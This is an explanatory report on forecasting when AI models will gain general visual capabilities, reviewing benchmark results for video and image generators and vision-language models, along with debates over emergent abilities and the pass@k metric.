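# Forecasting the arrival of general visual capabilities in AI models

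## What are general visual capabilities, and which models might have them?

General visual capability is the ability of an AI model to solve new visual tasks, from perception to reasoning, without training for each one. The idea comes from language software. Until a few years ago, translating a text, summarising it and answering questions about it took three separate models. One large language model now does all three and also writes computer code. Machine vision has changed less. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it to language processing before that change, because engineers used Segment Anything to outline objects and a YOLO model to draw boxes around them, and no existing model could solve arbitrary visual problems from a prompt alone. Models built or trained for one visual task, like these two, are called specialist models.

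The definition follows one by Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote that study and also contributed to a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), *Visual General Intelligence*. Geirhos writes of "any visual task", which, read literally, would disqualify people too, since few can judge a distance to the centimetre. The useful part of the definition is that the model must not need training for each task. Other contributors to the white paper instead emphasise creativity, or learning from continuous experience.

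A single photograph can illustrate the range. Suppose it shows a kitchen counter with a stack of bowls, a kettle, a sink and an open cardboard box. Five tasks, in rising order of difficulty, might be:

1. Outline every bowl.
2. Estimate how far each visible surface lies from the camera.
3. Predict what happens to the stack if somebody pulls out the lowest bowl.
4. Produce the same photograph with the kettle on the other side of the sink and nothing else changed.
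5. Find an order for packing everything into the box so that the lid closes and nothing breaks, and show each step.

Wiedemer and colleagues arrange visual abilities in four levels, each building on the one before: perception (the first two tasks), modelling how the world behaves (the third), manipulation (the fourth) and reasoning across space and time (the fifth). Engineers can already download one specialist model for finding outlines and another for estimating depth. A model with general visual capability would carry out all five tasks from plain instructions, as well as tasks its developers had not thought of.

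Two kinds of model are candidates. Vision-language models take images as input and answer in text. Image and video generators produce pictures.

### How a vision-language model works

The usual design has three parts. The first is a visual encoder. Software cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and the encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the encoder also refines each list in the light of all the others, so that it reflects the whole scene as well as one small square of it. The second part, a small network called a connector, converts these lists into tokens, the units in which a language model receives text. The third part is the language model itself. It receives the image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and predicts an answer token by token. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in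 *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

where x is the image, σ the text, ψ and φ the encoders for each, CONN the connector, and FLAT the step that joins the two sequences. Developers then train the system on pairs of images and text so that it follows instructions about pictures, a stage that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls visual instruction tuning.

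*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches then compresses these into 256 tokens. Each token therefore represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and any smaller detail is combined with its surroundings in the same token.

This design tends to lose fine detail, some of it before the model receives the image. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured what commercial services do to large images. In a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, a car 20 pixels wide reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide because the service shrinks the picture first. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph outright. Vohra and Xu also tested how well seven models could read printed five-character codes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could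 read half the codes when the capital letters were 4.2 pixels tall on a canvas 1,024 pixels wide, but the letters had to be 12 pixels tall on a canvas 8,000 pixels wide. Cutting real photographs into as many as nine tiles and sending those along with an overview raised accuracy on questions about small objects by 11 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. A poor score on small objects can therefore result as much from the service as from the model. Shrinking does not explain all of the loss, however, because Qwen3.8-27B received the three smaller canvases at full size and its smallest readable letters still grew from 5.4 to 9 pixels across them.

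The connector may also lose visual information. Li and colleagues listed each image's nearest neighbours, the images that the encoder represents most similarly, and checked whether they were still its neighbours after the connector. In two of the three models they tested, about half were. In the third, Qwen2.5-VL, which merges every four patches into one and so outputs 144 tokens instead of 576, nearly 90% of the neighbourhood ranking disappeared. But searches for matching bird photographs worked better with Qwen's representations after the connector than before it, so a change in neighbours doesn't necessarily make a representation worse. The results for individual patches are more telling. When the encoder's numbers for the patches that held the answer were hard to reconstruct from the connector's output, the models tended to answer wrongly.

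A model can also retain visual detail but fail to use it. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick which of four shapes matched a reference. Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 99% of the time with familiar shapes such as stars and circles. With invented squiggles that have no name, it was right 57% of the time, and only 38% when it reasoned step by step in words. Yet comparing the model's internal representations directly, without any verbal answer, identified the right squiggle 86% of the time, so the language model was not using information that was available to it. Training on the matching task improved the answers, which suggests that the failure comes from how the model was trained and not from a fixed limit of its design.

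A model that answers only in text also cannot produce an outline or an edited photograph. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) therefore had to break each standard vision task into a chain of questions with text answers to compare such models with specialists. They found that the models of 2024 and early 2025 were "respectable generalists" but trailed the best specialists on every task. GPT-4o correctly classified 77% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, compared with 91% for a specialist. The models did worse on geometry, such as depth, than on naming what a picture contains. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the study is better evidence of where such models are weak than of how far they now trail specialists.

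### How an image or video generator works

A generator learns to remove noise. In one common version of the method, the training program compresses a picture into an array of numbers b and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)ε + t·b

At t = 0 the mixture z is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished picture. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a text that describes the picture, and it learns to predict b − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, take 50 steps with Qwen-Image-2.1, an open image generator. Their network also receives a source photograph at every step, so the result has to fit both the photograph and the instruction. If the instruction is to paint one object white and everything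 else black, the finished picture is a white silhouette of that object.

Video generators extend this to a series of frames. The user typically supplies a text prompt and a starting image, which becomes the first frame. Google's Veo 3, the model that Wiedemer and colleagues studied, returned eight seconds of video at 24 frames a second, or 192 frames that could show a solution step by step.

Geirhos argues that learning to generate images teaches a model to see because generating a scene is harder than labelling it. A model that only has to label photographs can learn to answer "cow" whenever there is grass, while a model that has to generate the scene must get the cow, the grass, the light and the shadows right. The argument is plausible, but it also points to a weakness of these models. Basic noise-removal training rewards pictures that resemble the training data, with no separate penalty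 for breaking a rule.

*GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) tested three image generators on 2,005 puzzles that they had to solve by drawing the answer. The best, Seedream 5.0 Pro, scored 40.6 out of 100 under an automatic judge and 37.5 under human graders. It scored 96 on small Sudoku grids, but all three models did especially badly on mazes and matchstick puzzles, where the answer depends on preserving exact positions. A wrong picture is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to find the solution, found it but drawn it badly, or altered the puzzle.

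He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, tried to separate these possibilities for video. In one of their examples, each car must stay on its own coloured track, but the generated cars cross both tracks and walls. Spelling out the full solution in the prompt helped some models only to a limited extent, so part of the problem is execution. In half-finished videos from four open models, the researchers found that less than 1% of the changes from one stage to the next turned a wrong solution into a right one. The later steps mostly refined the initial solution or replaced one error with another. The best model overall, Seedance 2.0, scored 51 out of 100, but a middling score is partly a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only those that at least one leading model had solved in a trial and at least one had failed.

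How smooth a generated video looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) rated the older video generator Kling 1.6 at 77% for visual quality and 1.6% for reaching the right result, and describes an "Illusion of Reasoning".

### Models that combine both

The two kinds already overlap. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes three designs for models that both interpret and produce images. Chameleon converts images into tokens and predicts them one after another, as it does with words. BAGEL runs text and images through one network but generates images by removing noise. In Qwen-Image, a vision-language model processes the request and passes its internal representation to a separate generator. The successor that Lin and colleagues used has this third design, with a generator of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers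 in a network) and a vision-language encoder of 8 billion.

Such combinations might make up for the weaknesses of each part, with one working out the answer and the other drawing it. They also make it harder to tell which part an ability comes from. Even a product sold as a video generator may contain a language model that rewrites the user's prompt, as Wiedemer and colleagues note of Veo 3, and that language model, rather than the video model, may have solved a given puzzle.

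### How researchers describe and measure an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A model solves a task zero-shot if it works from an instruction alone, without training for that task. Benchmark tables often use the term more loosely, for any model that has not trained on that benchmark's own data, even if it has trained for the same task on other data.

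One example is Vision Banana, which Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) describe in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They made it from Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro by instruction tuning, which is further training, on relatively few examples, that teaches a model to follow task instructions and answer in a required form. When asked to colour the skateboard pure yellow, the model returns a picture from which a simple program can extract the skateboard's outline. On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, Vision Banana scored 69.9 out of 100 for the overlap between its regions and the true ones. The specialist SAM 3, the latest Segment Anything model, scored 65.2, and a specialist trained on Cityscapes itself scored 84.2. The table counts Vision Banana and SAM 3 as zero-shot because neither trained on Cityscapes, but Vision Banana had trained on outlining objects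 in other pictures, so its result is not zero-shot in the strict sense.

Gabeur and colleagues argue that the tuning only drew out abilities the generator already had. Drawing out an existing ability through prompting, repeated attempts, tools or light training is called elicitation. It is often debatable whether a given amount of training elicits an ability or creates it.

Repeated attempts have their own measure. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for a single problem

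pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average of this over all problems. With p = 0.2 on every problem, ten attempts give 89%. The same average success rate can hide something quite different: a model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others also succeeds 20% of the time, and its pass@10 is still 20%. Pass@k says little about multiple-choice questions, since ten blind guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. It also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Wiedemer and colleagues accordingly treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the ability exists, and only a rate close to one as a sign that it is reliable.

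### Why the date matters

The arrival date of general visual capability matters for planning in office automation, robotics, science and risk assessment. Software agents that work from screenshots must find small buttons and read small text, so the losses described by Vohra and Xu affect which office tasks a company can hand over to them. In robotics, Andrew Davison, writing in the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, envisions a machine that could tidy a messy kitchen. Deva Ramanan points out there that most demonstrations of legged robots use no camera input, so better vision would help some robots much sooner than others. Scientists often cannot collect more training data; David Fouhey notes in the same paper that nobody can go back and gather animal specimens from 1970. A model that needs no task-specific training would be most useful in such fields, if researchers could check its output.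 In risk assessment, evaluators mostly test for abilities they expect, so an ability that nobody trained for can be in public use before anyone has written a test for it. With even a rough date, evaluators would know when to start writing one.

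## What have image and video generators done without being trained for it?

The broadest evidence comes from Veo 3, which Google released in July 2025. That September, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an analysis of 18,384 videos they had generated with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. Without training either model further, they supplied a picture and a written instruction, such as to turn all the edges in a photograph into black outlines, and checked whether the video matched the instruction. Researchers call an ability emergent when it appears in a model although nobody trained for it, often after smaller or earlier models lacked it. Wiedemer and colleagues claim that Veo 3 has many emergent abilities, including early forms of visual reasoning.

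### What Veo 3 could do

In the first part of the study, the researchers tested 62 tasks, generated 12 videos for each and judged the results themselves. They sorted the tasks into four levels: perception, modelling, manipulation and reasoning.

Veo 3 succeeded most often at perception tasks. It sharpened a blurred picture in all 12 attempts and traced the edges of a photograph in 11, but coloured in each separate object correctly in only 4. The researchers say noise removal is the only one of these perception tasks that video models are explicitly trained to do. In modelling, Veo 3 showed a person laying a vase on its side believably in all 12 videos, but it got falling objects right in only half. In manipulation, it filled the gaps in a damaged picture every time, but coloured a black-and-white picture successfully in only 1 of 12 attempts.

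Veo 3 was least reliable at reasoning. It solved a small Sudoku in 8 of 12 videos, drove a robot to a blue area in 7, led a mouse through a maze to its cheese in 2 and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in 1. The success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. When Veo 3 was asked to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, a tool brought out the walnut in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of those 11.

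The researchers count a task as an ability even if the model succeeds only once in twelve attempts, so their list is much longer than a list of dependable abilities would be. They also concede that the language model that rewrites the prompts probably solved the Sudoku. To check whether a language model could explain other results, they gave three of the reasoning tasks (robot navigation, mazes and symmetry) to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and it could not reliably solve them from the picture. The video model is therefore the more likely source of those three abilities, but the researchers did not run this check on the other reasoning tasks.

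Wiedemer and colleagues also list Veo 3's failures. Its depth maps only separated foreground from background. It could not follow arrows showing which way balls should roll, tie a knot, fold a T-shirt or find the word CHEAT in a grid of letters. In one video, a glass fell to the floor and came to rest upright and unbroken. The researchers argue that their results are a lower bound, because a different prompt or starting picture might have worked. This is fair, since their own tests show how much wording matters, but it also means that no failure could count as evidence that the model lacks an ability. They chose the successful prompts with care, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer successes.

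The second part of the study measured seven tasks on larger sets of pictures, usually with ten videos per picture. Five of them have a clear headline number:

| Task | Test material | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 50 photographs | 0.77 out of 1, best of ten | 0.90 for the best specialist |
| Segmentation (colouring in every object) | 50 photographs with one to three large objects | 0.74 overlap with the true regions, best of ten | 0.73 for the image generator Nano Banana |
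| Cutting out animals and lining them up | 54 pictures of one to nine animals | Right number in up to 93%, best of ten | 69% from ten random guesses |
| 5×5 mazes | 50 mazes | 78%, best of ten | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern | 25 shapes and 25 random patterns | 48% of shapes and 68% of random patterns, one attempt with the best prompt | 8% and 4% with the worst prompts |

Veo 3 did worse than the best specialist models at edge detection and segmentation. Part of the gap in edge detection comes from the scoring, which counted it as an error when Veo 3 traced leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped. In segmentation, asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the score from 0.66 to 0.74, possibly because green screens are common in video.

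The sixth task was editing photographs on instruction, with three people judging the results. Veo 3 preserved detail and texture well, but it tended to add motion, for example by moving the camera or animating people it had not been asked to change. The seventh task was visual analogy, in which the model was shown an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to a second object. It managed changes of colour and size. On reflection and rotation it scored below the one in three expected from guessing, because it consistently reflected or rotated objects around the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer from ten videos made these scores worse, so extra attempts do not fix this kind of error.

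### Chain of frames

The maze task shows how a model might work through a problem by generating a video. The starting picture contains white paths, black walls, a red circle and a green circle, and the prompt calls for a video in which the red circle slides along the white path and stops on the green circle. The red circle moves slightly from one frame to the next. At a junction, the frames take it into one branch or the other, and each new frame has to continue from the circle's current position. A program traces the red circle through the video and rejects any attempt in which the circle jumps a wall, clips a boundary or reaches a goal that has moved.

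Wiedemer and colleagues call this a chain of frames, after chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The frames correspond to the written steps.

On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid route at least once in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, against 14% for Veo 2, which mostly failed by making illegal moves early in the video. That is a large improvement for models released a few months apart. Veo 3 may still have been unreliable, because if all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per video would be enough to reach 78% in ten attempts. Nano Banana, which draws the whole route in one picture, did as well or better on rectangular mazes but failed on every irregular one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, worse on 9×9 mazes, and generally poorly on mazes given as images. Wiedemer and colleagues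 conclude that solving a visual problem step by step in a visual medium helps.

Video generation is only partly comparable to written reasoning. A language model finishes one step before it starts the next, while open video generators such as Wan 2.2 remove noise from all the frames of a clip together. He and colleagues examined half-finished videos from open models that took 40 steps to remove the noise. The visible solution stayed the same between the third and fourth steps in 70% of cases, and over the second half of the steps in 91%. The models had therefore largely settled on a route for the whole clip near the beginning, and the order of the frames may not be the order in which they found the solution. *ViDecide* (2026) describes video models trained to generate frames in sequence and to stop when the task is done. They did better than models that generate clips of fixed length on every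 benchmark in the comparison, which suggests that working in sequence helps, but they needed extra training to do it.

### A less favourable test

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published a month after the Veo 3 study, is a more sceptical assessment. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 items covering 12 kinds of reasoning, including following a path, folding shapes in three dimensions, physics, rotation, counting, reading charts, clicking on the right part of a screen and finding structures in medical images. Six models produced six videos per item, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each video from 0 to 4 on five criteria.

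No model averaged as high as 2. OpenAI's Sora 2 came first with 1.72, followed by Sora 2 Pro with 1.66, two versions of Veo 3 with 1.45 and 1.44, Seedance 1.0 Pro with 1.41 and Kling v1 with 0.64. Some models passed 2 in single categories, and the highest such score was Seedance's 2.30 in rotation. But each category had only about five items, so these differences are weak evidence of what each model is good at.

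The scores on the five criteria are more informative than the averages. Kling v1 had the best score for visual stability, 2.43, but that criterion measures only how steady the picture is, whatever it shows. The same model scored 0.01 for following the instruction, where the best score was only 0.59, from Sora 2. Much of an overall score of 1.7 therefore comes from smooth video with the right thing in view, and it does not mean that the model was nearly half right.

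The pattern is clearer in Guo and colleagues' case-by-case review of Veo 3's videos. Veo 3 could find a handbag in a street scene, rotate a simple figure by a small angle, bounce light off a mirror plausibly and follow a short path with few branches. It did badly once a task had many steps or an exact constraint. In mazes with many branches, it took wrong turns and skipped from place to place. When it folded a flat pattern into a cube, the surfaces cut through each other, and its gears turned without meshing. Asked to connect numbered points, it tended to draw something symmetrical or meaningful instead, and kept drawing after it should have stopped. In a kitchen task, it made a new cucumber appear instead of moving the one on the table.

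The two teams largely agree on the facts but draw different conclusions. Both found that Veo 3 can do things it wasn't trained to do, that short and local changes usually look right, and that rotation, exact geometry and long sequences often go wrong. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to become general-purpose models for vision, as language models did for text. They base this on the large improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 and on the rise in scores with repeated attempts. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are not ready to reason on their own and would be more useful as a visual aid to a separate reasoning model. They think the models reproduce patterns from their training data rather than apply principles.

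This disagreement arises partly because the studies were designed differently. Wiedemer and colleagues mostly report the best of ten videos, which is a good way to test whether an ability exists at all. Guo and colleagues average over six, which is closer to what a user would get, and they took many items from benchmarks meant for models that answer in text. Neither conclusion follows directly from the results. The single gain from Veo 2 to Veo 3 is too little to establish a trend. Low scores can show that a model is unreliable, but not that its successes were only copied patterns, because a model that had learned a principle but often drew it badly would also score low.

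### Do longer videos help with planning?

If frames work like written steps, a longer video should help with a harder problem, just as more written reasoning often helps a language model. *Thinking in Frames* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an effect for mazes, using a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, an open video generator from Alibaba.

The study describes its results as zero-shot, but it fine-tuned the model on both of the tasks it tested, mazes and tangrams (puzzles in which seven flat pieces must fill an outline). The training mazes ranged from 3×3 to 6×6. The new elements in the tests were larger mazes, longer routes, new icons and new outlines. The study is therefore evidence of how far a trained skill generalizes, but not of abilities that appear without training.

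The skill partly carried over to mazes unlike those in training. The video model reproduced the correct route in 96% of mazes of familiar size, 90% at 7×7 and 80% at 8×8. Replacing the moving icon with one it had never seen made little difference. On routes longer than any in training, its success rate fell to between 32% and 44%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that had trained on the same task and answered in text, solved none of these longer routes. The video model could also sometimes move diagonally through irregular mazes, although every maze in its training had only horizontal and vertical moves.

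The training videos were 81 frames long. When Li and colleagues let the model generate up to 121 frames, it solved more of the larger mazes and more of the long routes. At 141 frames, its results on long routes got worse, though they were still better than at 81. They attribute the drop to the way the model encodes each frame's position in the clip, which works poorly for clips much longer than those it trained on.

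It is less certain that the extra frames amount to extra thinking. Longer videos might help only because a long route doesn't fit into a short one. To test this, Li and colleagues fixed the number of frames for each square the icon crosses, so that longer routes got longer videos. Going from five frames per square to seven or nine still helped, which suggests that lack of room is not the whole explanation. The extra frames might also help because the icon moves less from one frame to the next, and small movements may be easier to draw without hitting a wall. As evidence of extra thinking, the researchers describe a few long videos in which the icon started in the wrong direction, stopped, turned back and took the right route, although the training videos contained no such corrections. These are selected examples, and the researchers give no count of how often this happened.

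The effect also did not carry over to tangrams. The model completed 61% of new outlines when the pieces only had to slide into place, but only 22% when it also had to turn them. More frames brought no significant gain in the sliding version, where the limit seems to be keeping the shapes intact while they move. Qwen-Image-Edit, a 20-billion-parameter image generator fine-tuned to draw only the finished puzzle, did better in both versions, with 76% and 43%. The intermediate frames therefore gave no advantage on this task, although the difference in model size makes the comparison uneven.

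More accurate answers also do not prove that a video's intermediate frames contributed to them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, describes results from a successor to MME-CoF in which answers could become more accurate while the intermediate frames stayed inconsistent or showed things that were not there.

### What the generators of 2026 still get wrong

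Two benchmarks compare newer models. In August 2026, He and colleagues tested nine video generators on VGI-Bench, which has 27 kinds of task, mostly set in realistic scenes. A vision-language model rated how close each video came to the goal and how well it kept to the rules. The score multiplies the two ratings, so a video that reaches the goal by breaking the rules loses most of its credit. In November, *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) listed published scores from VBVR-Pro-Bench, which has 500 puzzles of 100 types and uses a program to compare each video with a known correct answer.

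| Video generator | VGI-Bench (out of 100) | VBVR-Pro-Bench (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 0.499 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | – |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 0.392 |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | – |
| Gen-4.5 | 36.6 | – |
| Wan 2.7 | 35.7 | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 0.309 |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 21.6 | 0.182 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 19.1 | – |
| LTX-2.3 (open) | – | 0.112 |

The four models that appear in both columns rank in the same order, even though the tasks and scoring differ. This makes the ranking less likely to be an accident of one benchmark. Neither benchmark repeats the tests of the Veo 3 study, so the scores cannot show whether the rapid improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 continued.

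Video generators still struggle with rules and long sequences. On the structured puzzles in VGI-Bench, Veo 3.1 scored 31.8 at the easiest level and 13.5 at the hardest, and Wan 2.2 fell from 17.1 to 5.6. MiniMax-H3 was an exception, with scores close to 50 at every level. *ViDecide* reports that two versions of Wan 2.2 solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of a set of multi-step tasks, even after developers had trained them on a large collection of reasoning videos.

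The models also mishandle contact between objects. In one VGI-Bench example, somebody tilts a laptop and the cup standing on its lid stays where it is. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) examined chains of events in which one object sets off the next. Its main finding is that the models often get wrong when an object should start to move and how it should respond to a collision or a loss of support. These errors usually occurred together with objects changing shape or identity.

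Video generators also still alter things that should stay the same. In one VGI-Bench maze video, a second car appeared halfway through. *Motion Without State* (2026) counted how often generators left a simple scene intact while something moved through it. Six models did so in 96% to 100% of videos of a plain track, so the best generators can now keep a scene intact when nothing disturbs it. All of them did worse when the moving object struck parts of the scene. LTX-2.3 shifted fixed parts of the scene in 71 of 72 such videos, and the small version of Wan 2.2, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned, kept the scene intact in only 1 of 72.

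Image generators avoid some of these problems because they only have to show the result. On versions of the VGI-Bench tasks that a single picture can answer, Nano Banana Pro succeeded in 55% of cases, while the open model BAGEL succeeded in less than 1%. Image generators too have trouble preserving the rest of the picture. *GenPuzzle* lists this among their severe failures, along with geometry.

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) mainly blames reasoning rather than the ability to generate pictures. It argues that a video model given only a written description lacks a structured grasp of the rules and of what would count as success. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests otherwise, because the models often failed even when the prompt spelled out the whole solution. Both explanations can be true, each for different tasks.

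Other AI systems can already solve most of the same puzzles. Luo and colleagues gave the VBVR-Pro-Bench tasks to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Each agent received the same starting picture and instruction as the video models, and had one attempt to write a program that drew the answer video without using an image or video generator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.923, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.894 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.893. The best video model scored 0.670, even though its developers had trained it on the benchmark's types of puzzle. The comparison favours programs, because most of these answers can be calculated from the first picture and code measures positions exactly. The gap was smallest for tasks about transforming objects over time, which video models may learn more naturally. Still, these results weaken the case for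 solving visual problems by generating images or video, which rested partly on Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on pictures of mazes in 2025.

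## How can one tell whether a surprising visual capability has emerged?

When researchers call a capability emergent, they may mean that nobody trained the model for the task, that earlier or smaller models could not do it, or that it appeared suddenly. Testers need information about the training data to tell whether the model was trained for the task. They need to run the same test on earlier or smaller models to tell whether those models lacked the ability. To show that it appeared suddenly, they need results from a series of models, scored with a metric that does not jump when the ability improves gradually.

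Veo 3 succeeded with mazes, and Wiedemer and colleagues write that nobody trained it for the task, which is plausible. But Veo 2 had already solved 14% of the 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, so the earlier model had a weak form of the ability. Comparing only two models cannot show whether progress was sudden, because a straight line passes through any two points.

### The debate about sudden jumps

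The debate began with language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They added that extrapolating from the steady improvement of small models would not have directly predicted such an ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models typically do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do much better.

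In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their case, an all-or-nothing score such as exact match can rise suddenly while the probability that the model assigns to each correct word improves smoothly.

Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They saved versions of language models during training and tested them on two multiple-choice exams. They measured accuracy and two continuous scores: the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. All three improved markedly only once the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, had fallen below a certain level. They therefore defined emergence by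 training loss instead of model size.

Later work mostly concludes that some sudden jumps in ability are real and others are produced by the way ability is scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on what the score shows about mastery of it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, accepts that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but finds that others remain. For example, copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging easy and hard tasks can create an apparent threshold. It recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the score or prompt is changed and when different kinds of task are scored separately, and looking for the mechanism inside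 the model that would explain it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, but the arithmetic of scoring and averaging applies equally to visual tasks.

### How a score can create a jump

Suppose a maze needs 20 correct moves and the score counts only complete solutions. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and the moves are independent, it solves the maze with probability p²⁰. For a five-move maze, the probability is p⁵.

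| Accuracy per move | Correct moves out of 20, on average | 20-move mazes solved | 5-move mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | 95% |

Four successive models with these accuracies would go from failing almost all of the long mazes to solving most of them, even though accuracy per move rose by less than a quarter. On the short mazes, the same models would improve steadily. When the capability appears to arrive therefore depends partly on the maze length the tester chose.

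The jump still matters to anyone who needs complete solutions, since a route with one illegal move is useless to them. But a forecaster who had tracked accuracy per move would have predicted it.

Real video models do not follow this formula exactly. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) tested Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5 on more than 480 mazes, many of which show an elf crossing ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole. Longer routes lowered the success rate, while the number of obstacles made almost no difference. The models failed abruptly at routes of about 12 steps, whereas a constant accuracy per move would produce a gradual decline. The moves are also not independent. On 4×4 mazes, the pattern of movement after five of Wan's 40 noise-removal steps was already 93% similar to the final one. The formula shows that scoring alone can make a capability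 seem to emerge suddenly, but there may also be a real threshold.

A graded score can help distinguish a model that is close to having a capability from one that is far from it. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested agents built on Claude, Kimi and Qwen models on 50 mazes each, and they succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts. Their progress through the mazes suggests that they were not close to solving many more. At its closest, the median attempt was still 47.5 actions from the goal, and no failed attempt ended within three actions of it. The success rate alone could give the opposite impression, because in the 20-move example a rate of 4% would mean about 85% accuracy per move, and a small improvement in that accuracy would bring many more solutions.

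### What repeated attempts can hide

All-or-nothing scores can hide partial progress, while pass@k can make an unreliable ability look dependable. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and all the mazes are equally hard, then

0.78 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so p = 1 − 0.22^(1/10) ≈ 0.14

and each video succeeds only about one time in seven. The same calculation for Veo 2, with its 14% in ten attempts, gives 1.5% per video.

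Veo 3's pass@10 of 78% on the 50 mazes is consistent with an average success rate per video of anywhere from 14% to 78%. The average would be 14% if all the mazes were equally hard. But mazes differ in difficulty, which makes the true average higher, because most of the ten videos may succeed on an easy maze and pass@10 counts that maze only once. The average would be 78% if Veo 3 always solved 39 of the mazes and never solved the other 11.

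Wiedemer and colleagues graph the single-attempt results for these mazes but don't give the number. They write that scores generally rose substantially between one attempt and ten, so the single-attempt rate is probably well below 78%. The only single-attempt rate they state for a maze is 17%, or 2 of 12 videos, for a mouse looking for its cheese. That is close to 14%, but it comes from one maze of a different kind.

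A later benchmark, *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), shows how badly the equal-difficulty assumption can fail. It tested Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 on 309 problems, including mazes, dice, physics experiments and sums, and measured success after one, four and eight attempts. The predictions below come from applying the formula to each model's single-attempt score.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, predicted | Four attempts, measured | Eight attempts, predicted | Eight attempts, measured |
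|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 20.3% | 60% | 34.3% | 84% | 43.2% |
| Sora 2 | 23.3% | 65% | 46.1% | 88% | 58.6% |

Extra attempts helped much less than the formula predicts, because each model succeeded often on some problems and rarely or never on others. Applying the formula in reverse to Veo 3.1's eight-attempt score would give a single-attempt success rate of 7%, about a third of the actual rate. Neither score can be reliably calculated from the other, so a tester should report both.

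Testing a model too few times can also miss a weak ability. A model that succeeds on 14% of attempts has a 40% chance of failing six in a row and a 16% chance of failing twelve in a row. Guo and colleagues generated six videos per problem and Wiedemer and colleagues usually ten or twelve, so Veo 3 may occasionally be able to do some of the tasks that either team lists as failures.

### Training data and prompt rewriters

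Kataoka and colleagues write that it remains hard to tell whether a vision model's ability comes from its training data, the task design, the prompt, the model's size or the component that turns its internal representations into an answer. After a surprising success, a tester can rule out some of these explanations one at a time.

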